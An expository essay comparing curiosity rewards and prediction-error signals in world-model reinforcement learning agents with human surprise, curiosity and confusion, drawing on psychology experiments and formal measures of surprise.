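# Surprise, curiosity and confusion in world-model agents: are prediction-error signals epistemic emotions?

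## World-model agents, curiosity rewards and epistemic emotions

A world-model agent is a program that learns to predict what it will observe next and uses those predictions to choose its actions. Designers often give such an agent extra reward for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, that it has seldom met or that it is uncertain about. Engineers call this reward curiosity, and the signals behind it resemble surprise, interest and confusion in people. Psychologists and philosophers call these human states epistemic emotions, which are emotions about how one's beliefs or understanding fit the world. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on what each signal measures and what it does inside the agent.

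### How the agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent improves its behaviour through trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze or the current image from a camera. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each state. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the standard formulation, in which the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps until the reward arrives. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so distant rewards count for less.

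Since the agent cannot know its future rewards, it keeps a value estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that should follow from taking action a in state s. A common algorithm, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and α scales each correction. The term in brackets is a reward prediction error, the error in predicting how much reward was coming. A world model's errors are about what the agent will observe, and either kind of error can occur without the other. For example, a lever that opens a hidden door but gives no reward may produce a large observation error and no reward error.

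Q-learning works without any knowledge of how the surroundings behave. A world model provides that knowledge through a learned network that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next observation. The term has other uses, and in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". In the same article, Yann LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", which is the sense relevant here. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described an organism trying out alternatives on a small-scale model in its head.

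Dreamer, a widely used line of world-model agents, applies the idea in a cycle. The agent acts and stores its experience, and the world model trains on it. Starting from stored states, the model then generates short imagined sequences, and the policy learns from these without interacting with the real environment. The agent then uses the improved policy to collect new experience. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), for example, used imagined sequences of 15 steps for a simulated driving agent.

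### Why designers add a second reward

Collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). An untrained agent pressing keys at random will almost never find one. If the diamond is the only source of reward and all the agent's value estimates start at zero, the bracketed term in the formula above stays at zero until the agent finds one. Until then, the estimates don't change and the policy has nothing to learn from.

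Designers therefore add a reward that the agent can earn anywhere:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The agent computes the intrinsic reward from its own predictions or experience, and β sets its weight. Moerland and colleagues note that a curiosity reward can occur in any state, because it depends on the agent's history and model, whereas a food reward can occur only where there is food. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same sum with a weight that may shrink over time, and warns that a bonus that never fades may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. Some designers avoid mixing the two rewards by using them at different times. Khanzada and Kwon, for example, trained their agent first on intrinsic reward alone and then on task reward alone.

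World-model agents now carry out long tasks in games and simulators, though curiosity rewards play only a modest part in this. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without access to the game itself, and the agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes. Its policy learned from task rewards, and an agent limited to recordings cannot collect new experience. In robotics, Nvidia's DreamDojo turns motor commands into simulated video of their results, which developers can use to test policies and plan (The Decoder, *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*). Khanzada and Kwon report that driving research mostly uses intrinsic reward as a small bonus alongside the task reward, but their own agent spent 500,000 steps in a simulator with intrinsic reward alone. In the broadest comparison, Keller and colleagues tested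 24 intrinsic rewards in one Dreamer framework. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall, although the best single reward varied with the environment. In Craftax, a survival and crafting game, their best agent scored 15.8 after five million steps of curiosity-driven play and 500,000 steps of task practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

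A prediction can fail because the model has more to learn or because the world contains chance. Uncertainty that more data would remove is reducible, or epistemic. Uncertainty that no amount of data removes is irreducible, or aleatoric. For squared error the two add up exactly. If a model predicts the value m for an observation x whose true average is μ, then

expected squared error = (μ − m)² + variance of x

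The first term shrinks to zero as the model learns, while the second stays constant. For example, if a model predicts 5 for every roll of a fair die, its expected squared error is about 5.17, of which 2.25 comes from the poor guess (the true average is 3.5) and 2.92 from the die. Training can move the guess to 3.5, which reduces the error to its minimum of 2.92.

An agent observes only its total prediction error, which doesn't show how much comes from ignorance, which learning can reduce, and how much from irreducible randomness in the environment. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) treats the ability to distinguish the two as a route to more efficient exploration. Curiosity rewards differ from one another in large part because they try to separate these errors in different ways.

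### The emotions

Everyday language uses surprise, interest, curiosity and confusion loosely, and even specialists have not settled the terms. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, note that no scientific consensus exists on how to define curiosity for the purposes of measurement. The working definitions here follow Noordewier and Gocłowska (2023), in *Shared and Unique Features of Epistemic Emotions*:

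- Surprise is the response to something that differs from what one expected. It interrupts ongoing thought and activity and moves attention to the unexpected thing.
- Curiosity is the wish for a specific piece of missing information, such as the answer to a trivia question.
- Interest is a more general motivation to engage with new information, without any particular gap to fill.
- Confusion is the response to a lasting mismatch between new information and what one already knows. It involves an impasse, and usually a wish to get out of it.

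The psychologist Daniel Berlyne gave an early reason to expect a link between such states and something a machine could compute. In a 1965 passage that Oudeyer and colleagues quote, he argued that novelty, surprisingness and ambiguity all depend on comparing pieces of information, such as what one expected and what one perceives. A world model's prediction error is this kind of comparison.

Noordewier and Gocłowska tested how the emotions differ in people in two online studies of adults in the United Kingdom, analysing answers from 411 participants in the first and 392 in the second. Each participant recalled a time they had felt one of six emotions, assigned at random: awe, surprise, curiosity, interest, confusion or boredom. They then used seven-point scales to rate what caused the emotion, how it felt and what it made them want to do. The table shows the main differences found in both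 studies, each measured against the average of all six emotions.

| Emotion | Cause | Feeling | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awe | exceeded expectations, sufficient information | positive, energised, small | little avoidance |
| Surprise | disconfirmed and exceeded expectations | positive, energised | little avoidance |
| Curiosity | too little information | energised | strong exploration, little avoidance |
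| Interest | sufficient information | positive, energised, able to cope | strong exploration, little avoidance |
| Confusion | complexity, too little information, disconfirmed expectations | negative, low in energy, unable to cope | strong avoidance |
| Boredom | little novelty or complexity | negative, low in energy | strong avoidance, little exploration |

Confusion is unusual because people who recalled it wanted to get away from the situation but still scored high, in absolute terms, on wanting to explore it. Noordewier and Gocłowska suggest that people want both to work out what they do not understand and to escape the feeling of not coping.

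The two researchers also drew a network of correlations among the ratings to find the features most strongly linked to all the others. Valence (how positive or negative the emotion felt), arousal, the sense of being able to cope, and avoidance were central, but none of the causes were. Consistent with this, the emotion a person recalled accounted for 70% of the variation in avoidance in the first study and 65% in the second, but only 16% and 17% of the variation in disconfirmed expectations.

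This makes it harder to infer an emotion from a prediction error. The error corresponds to a cause of surprise, and although the causes help distinguish surprise from interest, they are peripheral to what the six emotions share. A reward for error does imitate approach, since it draws the agent back to the source of the error, but feeling able or unable to cope has no obvious counterpart in that one number.

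One weakness of the evidence is that it relies on memory. Surprise passes quickly into other feelings, so people who recall a surprise may be rating the pleasure or disappointment that followed it. This could explain an unexpected result. Earlier research had tied interruption to surprise in particular, but participants here rated most of the emotions as interrupting, confusion most clearly, and surprise stood out on this scale only in the second study.

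### A house with three places

In this invented example, an agent explores a house where none of the three places below carries a task reward. The errors are in arbitrary units, and the last column shows the reward the agent receives if its intrinsic reward equals the prediction error and β is 0.5.

| Place | Prediction error | Irreducible part | Reducible part | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
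| Familiar corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| Lever that opens a hidden door | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Screen of random noise | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.90 |

On the first visit, the lever gives slightly more reward than the screen. After enough pulls, the model has learned what the lever does, so the error falls to 0.1 and the reward to 0.05. The reward from the screen stays at 0.90 indefinitely, so the agent ends up in front of it. Researchers call this trap the noisy television. A person would probably be startled by the opening door, go to see what was behind it, and lose interest in the screen within a minute. Signals that estimate novelty, learning progress or disagreement between models rank the door, lever and screen differently. One test of whether a signal matches an epistemic emotion is how closely its ranking agrees with what a person would feel.

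A good ranking would still leave open what the signal does once the agent has computed it. Oudeyer and colleagues review experiments with monkeys that show two quite different effects of information and novelty. In one, monkeys accepted slightly less juice in exchange for a cue that let them know what was coming, so the information acted like extra reward. In another, monkeys learned that certain new patterns meant no reward and stopped licking in anticipation, but the patterns still drew stronger visual responses and eye movements for dozens of further presentations, so they kept attracting attention after the monkeys had stopped expecting juice.

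A signal is a local bonus if it only changes the reward from which the policy learns. It causes global redirection if it changes attention, memory, action and learning together. The term β × intrinsic reward clearly resembles a local bonus. Surprise in people seems to do more, since it stops what they are doing and turns them towards the unexpected thing. When the hidden door opens and the error jumps to 2.0, does anything happen in the agent apart from a larger reward? If all of the agent's processing did turn towards the door, would the signal be an emotion, or only a better copy of what an emotion does?

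## How surprise redirects human thought and action

Psychologists usually study surprise by giving participants a simple task, repeating it until it becomes routine, then changing something without warning and measuring the effect on the task. Many of these experiments test the cognitive-evolutionary model of surprise, which *Toward a Process Analysis of Emotions* (Meyer, Reisenzein and Schützwohl, 1997) helped to establish. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviews the evidence for each of the model's steps. In the model, one signal changes what a person is doing, attending to and thinking about, a much broader effect than that of a local bonus.

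### From mismatch to revised belief

In this model, people understand the world through schemas, which are organised sets of beliefs about objects, places and sequences of events. A schema can produce surprise even when nobody has made a conscious prediction. *The dynamics of surprise and curiosity* (Noordewier, 2016) gives the example of a rabbit hopping into an office. Few people consciously predict that no rabbit will appear, but a rabbit does not fit their schema of an office. A person's active schemas represent the current situation and what will happen next, much as a world model does for an agent.

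Suppose a man is walking down a familiar corridor, talking on the phone, when a panel in the wall swings open. According to the model, this is what follows:

1. An innate detector, which runs all the time and outside awareness, compares the active schemas with incoming information. The man's schema for the corridor has no door at that spot, so the detector registers a mismatch.
2. The detector produces a signal. Its quality marks the fact that a mismatch has occurred, and its intensity reflects the size of the mismatch.
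3. If the signal exceeds a threshold, it automatically interrupts ongoing processing. The man breaks off in the middle of a sentence, whether or not he wants to.
4. His attention and other central resources shift to the panel.
5. The signal becomes conscious as the feeling of surprise. The feeling spreads the news of the mismatch through the whole system and makes him curious about its cause.
6. He analyses the event. He checks that he saw correctly, looks for a cause, and works out whether the event is good or bad for him and whether he needs to act. If necessary he revises his schema, and the next time the panel opens he needs much less time to deal with it.

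The interruption, the shift of attention and the feeling of surprise all happen automatically. The analysis takes effort, and how long it lasts depends on how difficult it is, how much time the person has and whether the answer seems worth finding.

Reisenzein and colleagues use the word surprise only for the detector's signal and treat the interruption as one of its effects. Noordewier uses the word for the whole interrupted state, which lasts until the person has understood what happened and is followed by joy, anger or some other response to the event itself. Both definitions separate surprise from the person's later evaluation of the event.

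### An interrupt and a signal without a message

The idea that emotions interrupt thought is older than the model. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) described the central nervous system as a serial processor, which handles one thing at a time, in an organism that has many needs and faces unpredictable threats and opportunities. Such a processor needs a way to end work on one goal so that others get their turn, and an interruption mechanism so that it can respond to urgent needs at once. Simon argued that the interruption mechanism has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion.

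Surprise fits Simon's idea with one difference. His interrupt serves urgent needs, but in the cognitive-evolutionary model a mismatch interrupts processing before the person knows whether the event is urgent. The man in the corridor stops talking before he finds out whether the open panel is dangerous, useful or irrelevant.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) developed the same line of thought. They called their account a conflict theory because it holds that emotions accompany interruptions and discrepancies among a person's goals and representations, and they counted Simon's paper among its forerunners. Reisenzein and colleagues credit them with two ideas used in the surprise model, that the signal is nonpropositional (it does not state that anything is the case) and that it reaches the whole system. Similarly, everyone in a building can hear and recognise a fire bell, but the ringing does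 not describe the fire, so people have to go and look.

A world model's prediction error is also a signal of this kind, since it can be a single number that measures how badly a prediction failed without describing what happened. Its lack of content is therefore no reason to reject the comparison with surprise. A bigger difference may be how many parts of the system receive the signal. In the human model, these include the parts that form beliefs and choose actions.

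### Measuring the interruption

Psychologists' standard design for studying surprise is the repetition-change paradigm. *Surprise and Schema Strength* (Schützwohl, 1997) used it with 130 students. On each trial, two words appeared on a screen, one above the other, and half a second later a small dot flashed above or below the pair. The students pressed one of two keys to show where the dot was. The words had nothing to do with the task. In the experimental groups, both words were black on white until one suddenly appeared in white on black, on the 3rd, 13th, 23rd or 33rd trial depending on the group. The control groups saw one white-on-black word on every trial.

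The change delayed the experimental groups' key presses by 30, 157, 269 and 245 milliseconds respectively, compared with the two trials before. The control groups showed no comparable delay. Delays increased with the length of the routine, then levelled off. Schützwohl argues that repetition makes a schema more rigid, so it takes longer to revise.

Another of his experiments supports this reading. All participants completed 35 ordinary trials before the change, but one group saw one of the two words in varying fonts. This group had looser expectations and needed less time to absorb the change, which delayed them by only 111 milliseconds, compared with 270 for a group that had seen a single font throughout.

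A late key press does not prove that an action stopped, however, because participants might only have been slow to start. Horstmann (2006), in *Latency and duration of the action interruption in surprise*, therefore used a continuous task. Participants alternately tapped two keys as fast as they could, roughly eight taps a second, whenever the letter T appeared, and rested when they saw an H. After three practice blocks and a few more signals, new objects appeared without warning around a T. Since the T was the signal to carry on tapping, anyone who stopped was going against the instructions.

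| Experiment | New objects | People analysed | Stopped tapping | Time until the stop | Length of the stop | Rated surprise (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 or 8 identical shapes | 33 | 79% | 222 ms | 974 ms | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4 identical or 4 different shapes | 18 | 83% | 202 ms | 1,074 ms | 7.7 |
| 3 | 4 identical or 4 different drawn faces | 20 | 95% | 240 ms | 949 ms | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1 shape or 4 different shapes | 24 | 54% | 193 ms | 981 ms | 6.2 |
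| Average | | | 78% | 214 ms | 995 ms | 7.2 |

Horstmann counted a pause only if a participant made no taps in two successive periods of 200 milliseconds. On average, 78% of participants paused by this standard, beginning about a fifth of a second after the objects appeared. The average pause lasted about a second. This is probably an underestimate, because a new signal replaced the T after 1.4 seconds and Horstmann treated any pause still under way as ending then.

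Surprise also stopped people faster than an instruction did. In the first experiment, participants took about 316 milliseconds to stop when they saw an H, the signal to stop, but surprised participants stopped after about 223. The comparison slightly favours surprise, because participants had to read the letter but only had to detect the new objects. Even so, a stop this early and against instructions is hard to explain as a deliberate choice.

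Horstmann doubts that the pause is simply a side effect of looking elsewhere, because people can tap while thinking about or looking at other things. Reisenzein and colleagues add that people in eye-tracking studies first look at a surprising object after about 400 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as the tapping takes to stop. They conclude that the interruption comes before the shift of attention. The two times come from different tasks with different surprises, so this order is plausible but not certain. Horstmann also allows that an unexpected event might demand so much attention that even automatic actions fail.

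### Where the attention goes

Immediately after the change, Schützwohl asked his participants which words they had just seen. In the experimental groups, 39% recalled the white-on-black word and 8% the ordinary one beside it. In the control groups, the figures were 8% and 6%. People were thus far more likely to remember the white-on-black word if they had not expected it. The extra attention to a surprising event can also make people miss what follows. Reisenzein and colleagues describe experiments in which people failed to see or remember things that appeared just afterwards, an effect that researchers call surprise-induced blindness.

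Surprised people also look for explanations. In two experiments in the review, participants rated a series of faces that ended with a secretly taken photograph of their own. Most said they had searched for an explanation, and most were seen looking around for a hidden camera or questioning the experimenter. Other studies found that unexpected events prompt more searching because they make people feel surprised. The feeling itself therefore seems to contribute to the search, although the evidence comes from statistical analysis of ratings rather than from changing the feeling directly.

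When people analyze a surprising event, they also check whether it matters for what they are doing. Meyer and colleagues tested this by changing the appearance of either the stimulus that participants had to respond to or an irrelevant one beside it. The change delayed participants longer when it affected the relevant stimulus. This is consistent with people returning to their task sooner when they can dismiss an event as irrelevant.

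Surprise correlates strongly with unexpectedness. When people remembered academic successes and failures, their ratings of how unexpected each result had been correlated with their ratings of surprise at .65 for successes and .73 for failures. In a quiz study, the average within-person correlation was .78. The quiz result is the most convincing of the three because participants rated their confidence in an answer before they learned the solution, so their memory of feeling surprised could not have influenced that rating.

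### When surprise goes away

If surprise serves to correct a schema, it should fade once the schema is corrected. Schützwohl tested this by showing 80 new participants the white-on-black word on ten trials in a row. The first appearance slowed responses by 24% to 86%, depending on how long the routine had lasted. On the next trial, response times in every group no longer differed reliably from normal.

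Schützwohl contrasted this with simple neural networks, which learn by changing the strength of their connections in small steps of a fixed size. He argued that the delay in such a network should therefore shrink gradually over several trials and take longer to disappear after a longer routine. His participants instead seemed to revise their expectations all at once. World models are also neural networks that learn through many small updates, so the same contrast applies to them.

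However, one exposure is not always enough to prevent later surprise. In *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays*, Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues (2006) gave 60 students a similar task and changed the display on trials 38 and 48. The first change delayed responses by an average of 435 milliseconds and the second by 376. Average surprise fell from 5.4 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The nine ordinary trials between the changes may have partly revived the old expectation.

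Four of the five groups in this experiment responded faster to the second change than to the first. The fifth group, which saw only a slight change in the background, responded more slowly. Most of its members apparently could not tell what had changed the first time, so they delayed their key press the second time to look more closely. This suggests that the other groups responded faster because they had understood the first change, not merely because they had seen one before.

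### Effects that failed to appear

Many theorists have treated raised eyebrows, wide eyes and an open mouth as the natural expression of surprise. Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues looked for this expression in eight experiments, but only 4% to 25% of participants showed any part of it, usually just raised eyebrows, and nobody showed all three components. In one experiment, which had two changes, all but one of the 60 students reported some surprise at the first change, but only three of the 57 with usable recordings visibly expressed it. Making the surprise stronger or leaving participants alone did not change these results. Electrical recordings from the facial muscles revealed few movements too small to see. Most participants nevertheless believed that they had shown a strong expression.

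The bodily evidence is mixed as well. Surprising changes often slow the heart and activate the sweat glands, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. But Reisenzein and colleagues report two studies suggesting that these reactions are responses to the stimulus's changed appearance, not its unexpectedness, while other results suggest the opposite. Pupils also widen after unexpected events, but they widen with mental effort in general.

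Different measures of surprise do not always change together. In Schützwohl's first experiment, a longer routine increased the delay but did not improve memory for the odd word or reliably raise ratings of surprise. The ratings did rise with the length of the routine in a later experiment that asked for them immediately, before any other question. If one signal directly set the strength of every effect, these measures should rise and fall together. The model can explain why they don't, because in it, much of the delay comes from revising a schema later. The length of a delay therefore does not directly measure the signal.

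People's reports of surprise have a similar problem, because people may judge their surprise partly by how much an event disrupted them. In one experiment by Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues, participants read the opening of a novel three words at a time until a burst of random tones and meaningless characters made the computer seem to crash. Those who were reading fast reported more surprise at the same crash than those who were reading slowly.

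A rival theory holds that surprise is mainly a sense of how hard an event is to explain. Its supporters have shown that people report less surprise when they have a partial explanation. Reisenzein and colleagues answer that an explanation may also make the event seem less improbable, which would reduce surprise under their own theory. They also cite a study in which children found an unexpected change much harder to explain than adults did but did not rate it as more surprising. This result counts against the rival theory, though comparing children's ratings with adults' cannot settle the matter. Under either theory, finding an explanation is closely tied to the end of surprise.

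### The five marks of global redirection

None of these sources offers a test that someone could apply to a machine. The following list combines the steps of the cognitive-evolutionary model with Simon's interrupt, Oatley and Johnson-Laird's system-wide signal and the experimental results:

- Interruption: above some threshold, the signal stops current processing. Horstmann's participants stopped tapping even though a letter told them to continue. An agent would have to break off an action, plan or computation that was already under way.
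- Breadth: several subsystems read the same signal. In people, unexpectedness affects action, gaze, memory and the search for causes. The face mostly fails to follow, so the mark requires several subsystems and not all of them.
- Reallocation: attention, memory or computation moves to the event, usually at the expense of something else. Schützwohl's participants remembered the odd word and forgot its neighbour.
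- Immediacy: the effect comes before any slow learning. The tapping stopped within about a fifth of a second on the first appearance of the new objects, so repeated experience of those objects cannot have produced the response.
- Resolution: the effect ends once the system has explained the event or dismissed it as irrelevant. In Schützwohl's second experiment the delay had gone by the next trial.

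The marks describe only what a signal does, so they can apply to a system whose feelings, if any, nobody can observe. They also leave open whether surprise is an emotion, which psychologists dispute. A signal may show some of the marks without the others. For instance, a program that stored unexpected events in a special memory but never changed its current action would show reallocation without interruption.

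### A mild surprise

People sometimes report surprise without any clear sign of interruption. In Horstmann's fourth experiment, nine of the 12 people who saw four new objects stopped tapping, but only four of the 12 who saw a single object did. The two groups' ratings of surprise did not differ significantly. After the apparent computer crash, 24 of 25 readers reported at least a little surprise, but only 16 said it had interfered with their reading. When Schützwohl changed the display on the third trial of his first experiment, the delay of 30 milliseconds was too small to distinguish from chance.

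These cases are somewhat difficult for the cognitive-evolutionary model, in which the same threshold governs both the interruption and the feeling, so anyone who feels surprised should also have been interrupted. Horstmann answers that a brief pause can escape measurement. People who saw one object had less to inspect, so their pauses may have been too short to meet his standard. His first experiment fits this explanation, because five of the seven people who failed the standard still had at least one gap of 200 milliseconds without a tap. Schützwohl's data are also less clear than they first appear, because the change on the third trial did produce reliable delays of 94 and 80 milliseconds in two later experiments.

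The answer is reasonable, but it cannot show that every surprise interrupts something. It is safer to conclude that strong surprises usually redirect people and mild ones may not. A mild surprise that leaves a person's activity unchanged is still surprise, even without global redirection. Likewise, an artificial agent's prediction-error signal does not fail the test just because small errors do not interrupt the agent, since the threshold for interruption may be higher. Large errors are more informative, such as the one in the invented house when the lever first opens the hidden door.

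### A loud noise

A sudden bang interrupts people even when it contradicts nothing they believe. Psychologists call this response startle, and Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues describe it as a reflex-like reaction to intense sensory input. Startle is also much faster than surprise. Horstmann notes that people blink less than 50 milliseconds after a loud noise, whereas his surprised participants took about 200 milliseconds to stop tapping. He takes this as evidence that startle depends on a different mechanism and is not just an extreme form of surprise.

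Startle meets the criteria of interruption and immediacy, but not resolution. The same noise can startle a person repeatedly, whereas an unexpected event becomes less surprising as it grows familiar. Someone who knows where a bang comes from may still jump at the next one. Startle and surprise often occur together in everyday life because most loud noises are also unexpected. The person blinks because the noise is loud, then stops to find out what happened.

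Some alarms that have nothing to do with surprise also show resolution. When a fire bell rings for a drill that everyone expected, people stop work, turn their attention to leaving, and return to their desks once the drill is over. The bell may show all five marks although nobody's expectations were wrong. A machine could likewise redirect all its processing whenever its battery ran low, then explain or dismiss the warning. The five marks would therefore show that a signal redirects a system. To count as a counterpart of surprise, the signal must also respond to a mismatch between what the system expected and what it observed.

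## Prediction error as a counterpart of surprise

Prediction error is the obvious candidate for a counterpart of surprise, but researchers use "surprise" for many quantities, and an event can be surprising by one measure but not by another. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 of these measures. It treats two as indistinguishable if one rises whenever the other does, because both then rank all events in the same order.

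### Five measures of surprise

Five measures matter most here. In the formulas, P(A) is the probability that a person or agent gave to event A before it happened.

- Improbability is 1 − P(A). It runs from 0 for an event that seemed certain to 1 for one that seemed impossible.
- Shannon surprise is −log₂ P(A), in bits. An event with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.
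- Contrast surprise is log₂(1 + P(M) − P(A)), where M is the event that seemed most likely. Macedo, Cardoso and colleagues (2009), in *Artificial Surprise*, describe an artificial agent that uses it.
- Bayesian surprise measures how far the event moves beliefs about how the world works. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new beliefs, Σ old(h) × log₂[old(h) / new(h)], summed over all hypotheses h.
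- Squared error is ‖x̂ − x‖², the squared distance between the predicted observation x̂ and the actual observation x. In curiosity rewards, x is often a list of features that a network has extracted from an image.

Improbability and Shannon surprise are indistinguishable, since both depend only on P(A) and fall as it rises. Squared error matches them only in special cases, such as when predictions are bell-shaped (Gaussian) with a constant spread. Suppose a forecast is wrong by 2 degrees both on a tropical island, where its standard deviation is 0.5 degrees, and in a mountain town, where it is 4 degrees. The squared error is 4 in both places, but people on the island would have more reason to be surprised. The Shannon surprise, calculated from the probability density, is about 11.9 bits on the island and 3.5 bits in the mountains.

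Bayesian surprise can differ from Shannon surprise even for a coin toss. If someone knows a coin is fair, heads gives 1 bit of Shannon surprise and no Bayesian surprise, because they learn nothing about the coin from the toss. If the coin instead lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both possibilities seem equally likely, heads still has a probability of one half and a Shannon surprise of 1 bit. But it raises the belief in the 80% coin from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives a Bayesian surprise of 0.32 bits.

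*Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) criticises Shannon surprise for treating unlikely events as unexpected and for ignoring what people already believe. The criticism about beliefs applies mainly when the probabilities come from an outside source, such as word frequencies, whereas a world model's probabilities come from its own experience. The other criticism, that an unlikely event may not be unexpected, is more serious for world models.

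### One chance in twenty

Two events can each have a probability of 0.05 even though one has a single alternative, with probability 0.95, and the other is one of twenty equally likely outcomes, such as a 7 on a fair twenty-sided die.

| Measure | Rival at 0.95 | Twenty equal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shannon surprise | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Contrast surprise | 0.93 | 0 |
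| Squared error | 1.81 | 0.95 |

The squared errors are sums of squared differences between the probability the model gives each outcome and 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it didn't. If the outcome that happened had a probability of 0.05 and only one rival, the error is 0.95² + 0.95². If it was one of twenty equally likely outcomes, the error is 0.95² plus nineteen times 0.05². Modirshanechi and colleagues show that this difference comes from how confident the prediction was. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) builds confidence into a measure that also combines Shannon and Bayesian surprise.

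The table leaves out Bayesian surprise because it depends on what the observer learns from the event. It is zero for a roll of a die known to be fair, but it can also be zero when another outcome was much more likely. A factory inspector who knows for certain that 5% of bulbs are faulty learns nothing about the factory from finding a faulty one, even though she expected that bulb to work.

Macedo and colleagues explain why their agent's designers switched from measuring surprise by improbability to measuring it by contrast. If three candidates are equally likely to win an election, no winner should be surprising, yet improbability gives each winner a score of 0.67. Contrast gives each winner zero, because no candidate was more expected to win than the others. An event can therefore be improbable without contradicting any expectation, and people's surprise seems to depend on such a contradiction.

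The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Reisenzein and colleagues report that contrast surprise fits people's ratings reasonably well in several situations with many outcomes, while improbability fits very well for quiz answers and lotteries with two outcomes. They suggest that improbability should work when people think of only two possibilities, the event and its absence. For example, a player who has bet on 7 with a twenty-sided die may divide the outcomes into "7" and "not 7". "Not 7" then has a probability of 0.95, so a 7 becomes surprising even though its own probability is still 0.05.

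Reisenzein and colleagues also show that both formulas can be derived from changes in beliefs about the outcome. Once A has happened, its probability rises to 1 and that of every alternative falls to 0. Improbability is the average size of the changes for A and not-A. Contrast surprise adds the sizes of the changes for A and its strongest rival, then takes the logarithm. These beliefs are about what happened, whereas Bayesian surprise as defined above concerns beliefs about how the world works. The inspector's faulty bulb can therefore change the first kind of belief without changing the second.

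An agent rewarded for improbability or Shannon surprise would get as much reward from the die as from a broken expectation. Squared error does slightly better in this example, but it still rewards the die about half as much as the broken expectation. None of these three measures distinguishes contradiction from ordinary unpredictability.

### From error to reward

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, turned prediction error into a reward for agents playing video games. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module avoids predicting individual pixels, because leaves moving in the wind would then trap the agent as a noisy television does. The module instead works as follows:

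1. An encoder turns the current state s, made up of the four latest game images, into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s). These are the learned features.
2. The agent takes an action a, and the encoder does the same for the next state, s′.
3. An inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s′) and predicts which action the agent took. Its errors train the encoder to keep whatever reveals the agent's own actions.
4. A forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). This is the agent's world model.
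5. The module calculates the intrinsic reward from the difference between the predicted and actual features:

intrinsic reward = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here η scales the reward. The forward model trains on the same squared error, so the reward for a predictable event shrinks each time the agent returns to it. The forward model helps train the policy through the reward, but it never plans the agent's actions.

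The inverse model also keeps the encoder from turning every image into the same 288 numbers. An encoder trained only to reduce the forward model's errors could do this and bring them to zero, which would leave the agent with no curiosity reward. But the inverse model is trained to predict the agent's action from the features, which would be impossible if they were always identical.

In the invented house, pulling the lever opens the hidden door, so the encoder should keep the door's position because it helps show what the agent did. The agent's actions don't affect the random screen, so the encoder can ignore it. This protection against noise disappears if the agent can change the noise, for example by switching channels on a noisy television.

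Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include both things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. But the inverse model gives a clear reason to keep only the things the agent controls, because a car that moves independently may reveal nothing about the agent's last action, even if it is about to hit the agent.

People's surprise does not have this limit. Schützwohl's participants, for example, were surprised by a colour change that they had not caused. A well-trained curiosity module might produce no error for such a change. Leaving out these changes makes the error more useful for exploration but less like human surprise.

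### What the reward achieved in 2017

Pathak and colleagues first tested the module in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game with nine rooms connected by corridors. The agent received a task reward only if it found a vest within 2,100 steps. When both agents started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, the curious agent learned the task quickly and an agent without curiosity failed. At 350 steps, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs. An otherwise similar agent that predicted pixels never succeeded. These figures are imprecise because each method had only three runs.

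The researchers then replaced 40% of the image with random noise and started the agent 270 steps away. The agent with the curiosity module still scored perfectly, but the pixel-predicting agent did much worse than it had without the noise. The researchers also tried replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers. None of those agents found the vest, so the benefit came from what the reward measured rather than from merely adding a changing number.

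They also compared the module with VIME, a method that rewards information gained about the environment and is therefore closer to Bayesian surprise. In the 270-step task, VIME averaged 46.1% and the curiosity module averaged 100%. However, the two methods trained their policies with different algorithms, so the gap does not show that prediction error is a better reward than a change in beliefs.

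In Super Mario Bros., the agent learned from curiosity alone and crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or avoid enemies without any reward for doing so, probably because dying cut off access to new parts of the game. Its progress stopped near a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

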